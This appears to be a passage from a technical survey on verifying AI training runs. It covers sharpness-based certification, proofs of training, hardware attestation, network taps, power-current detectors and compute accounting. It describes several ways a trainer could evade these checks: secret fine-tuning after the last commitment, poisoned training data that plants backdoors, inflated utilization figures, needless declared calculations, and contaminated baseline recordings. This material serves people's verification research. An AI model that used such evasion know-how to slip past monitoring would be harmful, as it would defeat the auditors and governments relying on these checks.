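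Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, look for signs of trouble that do not depend on the right test question. They start from the finished weights and take a short series of further training steps on random batches of the training data. At each step they measure the sharpness, which estimates how much a small change to the weights, in the worst direction, would raise the loss. Apart from a small constant, the score is

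standard deviation of log(s_t² / L_t)

where s_t is the sharpness and L_t the loss at step t. A low score means that the model stays stable, which in their experiments went with better performance on new data.

The trainer can prove in zero knowledge that the committed model and data give a score below a public threshold. Proving this took 89 minutes for VGG-11, an image network. Tan and colleagues estimate that proving all the training steps would have taken 118,671 hours, or 13.5 years.

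In their experiments, the score exposed models with backdoors that ordinary accuracy tests had missed. But the proof shows only that the score is correct. The evidence linking the score to the model's quality comes from experiments and from theory that assumes simplified conditions. The method also requires authentic training data. Tan and colleagues add that some hidden aims may have no statistical connection to the training data, in which case nobody could detect them from the model and the data alone.

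Proving every training step would expose a trainer that planted a backdoor by editing the weights or using undeclared data. But if the committed data contain poisoned examples, a correctly computed run will produce a backdoored model and a valid proof. Someone then has to search the data for them. A system like ZkAudit could do this without revealing the data, but only if the auditor can describe what a poisoned example looks like.

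## Showing that the committed run is the one that happened

Suppose the trainer in the example run completes all 100,000 declared steps, publishes its last commitment and keeps the 24 chips running for one more hour. In that hour it can fine-tune the finished model for another 360 steps, on more than 800 million undeclared tokens. This adds only 0.36% to the run, but a few steps may be enough to insert a backdoor. Every proof about the 100,000 steps remains valid, because those steps happened as declared.

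A trainer could also do the hidden hour of training before the first commitment. Deriving the initial weights from a seed prevents this for a model trained from scratch, but a trainer that starts from an existing base model could alter that model before committing to it. A trainer could also run a second, undeclared training job on other chips.

A customer who receives the weights can detect the extra hour of training by hashing them and comparing the result with the last commitment. A customer who only sends queries needs a proof of inference, or something similar, to tie each answer to the committed weights. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, current methods can probably tie answers to weights in this way. But if the trainer uses the altered model only in-house, outsiders have no weights or answers to check, so the auditor has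 to find out what the chips were doing in that hour.

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task into four claims: the declared work happened as declared, it followed the rules, known clusters did no other large-scale work, and no unknown clusters exist. A trainer that wants to cheat will pick the claim that the auditor checks least well, so the whole system is only about as strong as its weakest check. Commitments and proofs support the first two claims. The other two need evidence from the physical world. Apart from the chip snapshots that Shavit proposed, this evidence comes mainly from three kinds of device:

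| Device | What it observes | What it signs or stores | Whom the auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave or security chip | The code, data and weights that a machine loads | Signed hashes | The chip maker and whoever manages the keys |
| Network tap | Data passing between racks, servers or chips | Samples or hashes of the traffic | The makers and installers of the tap |
| Power meter or other sensor | Electric current, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Readings over time | The sensor's maker, and the source of the readings used for comparison |

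### Attestation by the machine itself

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert, a prototype by the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. As the server starts, the TPM records hashes of the firmware and critical system files, so any change to them alters the recorded values. A signed certificate then links the training procedure and data to the resulting weights. An auditor who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate.

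AICert worked only for fine-tuning on Microsoft's Azure cloud with data available online. No third party had audited it. Aguirre and Millet write that an auditor could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors, but they acknowledge that it cannot detect poisoned data, which could introduce a backdoor.

The certificate also covers only the job that produced it. The trainer could run the extra hour as a separate job and not request a certificate for it. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues outline a system in which every chip runs only approved system software, which signs a record of every job and stops the trainer from deleting any of the records. Like chip snapshots, this system would fail if the trainer could secretly disable it or disguise the weights.

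Many modern processors and some AI chips offer confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and lets the hardware attest to the code and model it has loaded. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests confidentially. However, *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current versions as typically unsuitable for large-scale training, or for running the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. Current versions also offer limited protection against physical attacks on the chip, so the chips' attestations would probably not be enough in a data center controlled by a hostile government.

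### Recording the traffic between chips

During the extra hour, the 24 chips would have to exchange results at each of the 360 steps. A network tap, a device that copies or hashes data passing through a cable, would record exchanges that don't match anything in the declared run. The sampled-proof design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues uses taps for this purpose.

The recorded traffic could reveal the model, so the auditor should not receive it directly. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the trainer commits to the evidence and later loads a random part of it into a secure environment, which releases only a report in an agreed format. Both sides rely on repeating the computations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment, so neither has to take the other's word that any digital component can be trusted.

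If the taps cover only the cables between servers, they can miss secret fine-tuning done inside one server. A model with 7 billion parameters fits on eight chips, which would need three hours to do the work that 24 chips do in one. Tapping the connections between individual chips would close this gap, but Baker and colleagues say that manufacturers would have to redesign or modify hardware that is often proprietary or built into the same package as the chip.

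An auditor can analyze traffic from a tap this way only if the traffic is unencrypted or the trainer shares the key, but confidential computing depends on keeping data encrypted. To combine the tap with confidential computing, the auditor would need a way to use the keys without weakening the data center's security.

Taps could also enforce a simpler rule that limits bandwidth between server racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers reducing these connections, which can carry about 400 GB per second, to internet speeds such as 100 MB per second. AI agents that only send text could still work. If the example run were spread over several racks, sending one full set of gradients (14 GB at two bytes each) would take 140 seconds, whereas a whole training step now takes 10 seconds. The limit would not affect training inside one rack, and it would slow fine-tuning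 with small adapters much less, because they have far fewer gradients to send.

### Measuring power from outside

A chip's power use gives some evidence of what work it is doing, even if the trainer controls all the software. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable, to record the current drawn by a graphics chip during 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. Kimpson then built a detector using only the recordings of idling and inference, the permitted work. The detector flags anything that looks different from these recordings, so it needs no examples of cheating.

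The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with permitted inference, a continuous monitor detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few for a precise estimate, but at that rate, monitoring the 24 chips in the example run would produce about 65 false alarms a day.

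These results depend on honest recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out the recordings of idling, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an auditor would quickly notice. A more dangerous failure occurred when the operator secretly ran training while the auditor was recording the permitted work. The detector could then treat training as normal and miss it later, without raising any alarm on permitted work. Auditors could make their own recordings on chips they control, provided those chips draw current the same way the operator's do.

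The test also made the task easier by treating all training as forbidden. If the trainer in the example run has declared its chips idle after the last step, the extra hour should be easy to notice. But if the trainer claims the declared run took an hour longer than it did, the auditor has to distinguish permitted from forbidden training, and both may use the same program on different data.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

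Compute accounting compares the total work a site could have done with the work the auditor can explain. Suppose the auditor examines two weeks at the site of the example run:

| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available: 24 chips for 14 days | 8,064 |
| The declared run, checked by re-running segments | 6,667 |
| Tests of the finished model, also checked | 473 |
| Idle time, confirmed by power meters | 900 |
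| Unexplained | 24 |

The 24 unexplained chip-hours are the hour of secret fine-tuning. In practice, the auditor could not calculate the remainder this precisely. Re-running segments can confirm how many operations the training required, but not how long the chips needed for them. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating this as

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

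where utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that the program achieves. If each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour and the program achieves 40% of that, the run's 9.6 × 10^21 operations explain 6,667 chip-hours. But if the trainer has found a way to reach 42%, the run really took 6,349 chip-hours. The trainer could then use the other 318 for secret work, which is 13 hours on all 24 chips. An auditor who assumes 42% to be safe would find 318 unexplained chip-hours even if an honest trainer had achieved only 40%.

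The auditor can make a second estimate of the number of operations by multiplying the energy used, taken from power readings, by the operations a chip performs per unit of energy. Operations per unit of energy vary with the type of arithmetic, the temperature and the amount of data the chip moves. Chip speed also varies. When Meta trained Llama 3, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, which for the example run would amount to 67–133 chip-hours. The auditor can also compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared program.

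A trainer can also hide computation by exaggerating the declared work. It could claim to have run the 473 chip-hours of tests twice, or submit a program full of needless calculations that it never carried out. An auditor can look for duplicate jobs and ask for intermediate results, but Baker and colleagues expect needless calculations to be especially hard to detect. They designed their framework for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and they recommend outside sensors mainly where a small amount of undeclared computing would not be a serious problem.

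*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly aims to make evasion either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. The extra hour would hardly matter under a limit on total computation, but it could ruin a model for a customer worried about backdoors.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose accounting for all of a company's computing. The company would log every job with its chips, code, data and owner, convert the totals into a common unit and estimate how much capacity was idle. It would then publish the share of computing spent on making AI more capable, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check the figures. They consider the basic version too easy to cheat, but believe additional measures could keep the error at about 6%.

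For a company with 100,000 chips, 6% of two weeks is about 2 million chip-hours, enough for 300 runs like the example. An error that large may be acceptable for a policy meant to slow a company's research as a whole, but it would be far too large for finding one secret run.

### What exists in 2026 and what is still planned

AICert and Kimpson's detector are working demonstrations on a small scale. At the May 2026 workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented another, a prototype that checks inference by recomputing a model's answers despite the small differences between runs. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists evidence about training, such as the amount of computation used, as a direction for future research.

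Companies have begun to build larger tests. The hardware engineering firm Amodo is creating a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The start-up Lucid Computing is running a testbed of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. These are the firms' own descriptions of work in progress, and they give no detection rates.

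At the workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined another idea, which is to test what is in a data center's memory. An auditor could fill the memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden model, and then ask for pieces of that data back without warning. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* says this kind of proof is probably practical, but that nobody has demonstrated a robust version. It also estimates that reliably removing saved models would require erasing more than 99.99% of a rack's memory. In a rack with 20 TB, erasing only 99.9% would leave 20 GB, enough for the example model's 14 GB of weights.

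Much current work focuses on verifying inference. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that such checks could support a pause on training by showing that chips run only permitted models. Any sign of training would then be evidence of a violation. Checking that training stays within agreed limits is harder but would let some training continue. Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into the inference-only approach.

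*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, judged that verifying rules for data centers could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. One of its schemes would need special hardware in data centers and a separate data center that both sides have verified. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey from December 1, 2026 by David (in Somerville), describes the technical tools as still not ready to deploy. David, who is not an expert and used AI agents heavily for the research, expects that if governments agreed to stop training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Better tools could allow the data centers to reopen.

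### Combining weak evidence

Because none of these devices is reliable enough alone, most proposals combine several. Suppose network taps, power readings and reports from employees each have a 50% chance of exposing the secret hour. All three would miss it 12.5% of the time if they fail independently, but 50% of the time if a shared weakness makes them fail together. Combining devices also helps only with the claims they cover. Three ways to monitor a known data center would not find a secret one. Finding it would take other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory.

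People who work on a model can provide evidence that does not depend on any chip. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection alongside audits, software records and hardware attestation. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. Employees could also reveal attempts to tamper with taps or chips. But an extra hour of fine-tuning might involve only one or two people, and companies may need fewer engineers as AI takes over more of their work.

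Trainers have good reason to resist this equipment, since a tap or sensor could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. To reduce that risk, both sides could agree on a simple, public design, take apart a random sample of devices and physically limit what the rest can transmit. Power readings reveal much less than network traffic, so they give the auditor less evidence but may be more acceptable between rival states.

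Cost is another objection, since precise accounting might require a sensor or tap for every chip. NVIDIA was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so installing the devices would be a huge job. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. Both sides might also need trusted clusters like Shavit's to analyze the evidence.

An auditor who re-runs work on the same type of chip as the trainer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues suggest having the trainer adapt its program to hardware the auditor trusts, then checking whether the results approximately match. The auditor could also simulate the suspect chip on trusted hardware. One expert they interviewed estimated that the simulation would take around 10,000 times as much computation, which would make it practical only for very small tests.
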